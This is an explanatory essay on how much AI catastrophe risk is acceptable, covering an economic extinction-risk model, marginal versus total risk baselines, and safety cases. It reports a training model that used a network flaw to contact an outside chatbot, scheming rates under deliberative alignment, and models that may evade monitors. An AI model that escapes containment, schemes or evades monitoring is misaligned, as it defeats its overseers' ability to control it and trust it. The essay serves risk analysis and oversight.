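The calculation needs a growth rate, a discount rate (how much less welfare counts for each year it lies in the future) and a level of risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With 30% growth, a 3% discount rate and a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept a risk of up to 0.28%. Here are the results for other levels of risk aversion.

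| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The large drop between 1 and 1.5 occurs because any value above 1 limits how good consumption can make life, so even unlimited wealth isn't worth much risk to people who are already well off. At 1 or below there is no such limit. The other two inputs matter much less when risk aversion is 1.5. Cutting growth from 30% to 5% lowers the acceptable risk to 0.11%, and discount rates from 0.2% to 5% give results between 0.08% and 0.28%.

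Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most studies of individual behaviour find values above 1. They also warn that it isn't obvious how people's attitudes to their own consumption relate to the risk of extinction.

The result also depends heavily on the level of consumption at which life has no value, which the model treats as bare subsistence. The published figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much, so someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1. On that scale, people already have 99.5% of the welfare that consumption can ever provide, so growth can add very little. If people consumed only 47 times the subsistence level, the same formula would give an acceptable risk of about 9% instead of 0.28%. The result is therefore much less robust than its stability under different growth and discount rates suggests.

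The acceptable risk is also conditional on AI taking over, so it isn't directly comparable with a P(doom) that includes the chance of no takeover. Someone who gives a 5% chance of extinction after a takeover should refuse the gamble if the limit is 0.28% and accept it if the limit is 9%. Someone who gives a 20% chance should refuse in both cases. A rough estimate can therefore be enough for a decision if it is far from the limit.

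Growiec and Prettner also asked how much consumption the planner would give up for safety if nobody could stop AI development. With a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The same planner would accept a 45% risk to get the AI in the first place. These choices are consistent because the planner values the AI enough to take a large risk for it, and for the same reason would give up a lot to reduce the risk. When consumption grows by 30% a year, losing 87.5% of it only puts people about seven years behind where they would have been.

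### Added risk and total risk

AI developers seldom make calculations like this. Many instead ask about what they call marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an analysis of company policies, notes that marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. The baseline might be what people can do without AI, the models available in an earlier year, or the company's own previous model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes a similar choice between a fixed historical standard and marginal risk.

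For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends the most intensive testing for releases that exceed the best closed models and much lighter checks for those well below them. It adds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines. Some companies also use marginal risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's reasoning that its release probably adds little risk if similarly capable models already have few safeguards.

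That reasoning makes sense for some kinds of misuse, because an attacker who can already use one dangerous model gains little from a second, but it doesn't work for accidents. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* describes a hypothetical careless biology laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, and argues that a second, equally careless one doesn't excuse the first. If their accidents are independent, one laboratory has an 11% chance of causing a pandemic within a year, and the two together have a 21% chance. Each adds about 10 percentage points even if the other already exists, so a correct calculation of marginal risk would also count against each laboratory. Misaligned AI may be more like the laboratories than like the attacker's second model, since each system could fail in its own way.

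*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accepts marginal risk as a measure for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones, such as rogue AI. It also recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

Even an increase stated in percentage points can mislead if the baseline changes. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophic attack was 1% before modern AI. A regulator approves any model that adds no more than 0.25 percentage points to the risk from models already available, and every new model adds 0.2 points.

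| Model | Added to the risk from existing models | Added since before modern AI | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 1.2% |
| 5th | 0.2 points | 1 point | 2% |
| 10th | 0.2 points | 2 points | 3% |
| 20th | 0.2 points | 4 points | 5% |

All twenty models pass, but the total risk is five times what it was at the start. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns about this kind of moving baseline and finds that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. Established risk management aims to reduce risk to an acceptable level. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often do not align with established frameworks.

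A 2% ceiling on total risk would have stopped the sixth model, and so would a limit of 1 percentage point above the risk before modern AI. Marginal risk measured from a fixed baseline can therefore serve the same purpose as an absolute claim, provided somebody has estimated the baseline.

A ceiling on total risk could block a sixth model that is no more dangerous than the fifth. Its developer could reasonably ask why the first five companies got the whole allowance, and a company acting alone can't control what the others release. But ignoring the total is also risky. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that if companies include competitors' expected models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes how standards could fall suddenly, when one company weakens its safeguards and many others follow, or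 gradually, through increases in risk too small for anyone to notice.

*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget", which limits the expected harm from each component of an AI system. This caps the expected harm from one system but not from all systems together, so a regulator would still have to decide how many budgets to grant.

Companies and lawmakers tend to set limits in words rather than numbers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. That sounds like a limit on total risk, but readers can't tell whether the limit is 1% or 0.001%. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, which both require developers to address very serious risks without stating a maximum probability.

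### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines one for AI as a rationale that the systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Both definitions require an absolute claim, so evidence that a system is safer than it used to be, or than a competitor's, isn't sufficient. The claim is still much narrower than P(doom), because it concerns particular systems in a particular setting.

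OpenAI moved towards safety cases in autumn 2026. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to match the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power. On 18 November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards from training to release, such as isolating models and monitoring what they do. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), explains that a model must pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The review covers both the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard.

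Much of the evidence for a safety case will be relative. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company has a central system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Stopping a model faster reduces the risk, but a safety case also has to estimate what the model could do before anyone gives the order.

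*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives another example. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules, cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Scheming here means secretly pursuing aims that conflict with what the model's overseers want. The odds fell by a factor of at least 11, a large improvement. But if the remaining rate were 0.5% and stayed the same in ordinary use, a million comparable tasks would still produce 5,000 cases of scheming. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that regulators, users and developers must decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate.

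To calculate the total risk from the reduction each safeguard provides, a developer has to estimate how often each safeguard fails when the others have already failed. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of attempting something catastrophic within a year, its containment fails to stop 10% of attempts, and the developer accepts at most a 0.02% risk of catastrophe that year. Without monitoring, the risk is 0.1%, which is above the limit.

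| Share of uncontained attempts that monitoring misses | Reduction in risk from monitoring | Total yearly risk | Below the ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.01% | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | 0.05% | No |

"Monitoring makes the model safer" is true in both rows, but only the first row supports a safety case. The second might be more realistic, because a model capable enough to escape containment may also be good at avoiding monitors.

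A developer can also argue from an earlier model. If it has already shown that one model's risk is below 0.02%, it can try to show that the next model is no riskier in the same use. This comparison is enough only because the developer has established an absolute claim about the first model. If the first model passed only because it was no riskier than the one before it, someone has to trace the comparisons back to a model whose risk the developer estimated.

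MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argued that five earlier company documents fell short of what mature safety fields expect, even though the worst outcomes in those fields are far less serious than extinction. Engineers in those fields also don't have to worry that the system they are testing will try to mislead them. OpenAI's reviews may prove stricter than the frameworks MIRI criticised, but outsiders will find that hard to judge unless the company publishes how much risk it will accept.
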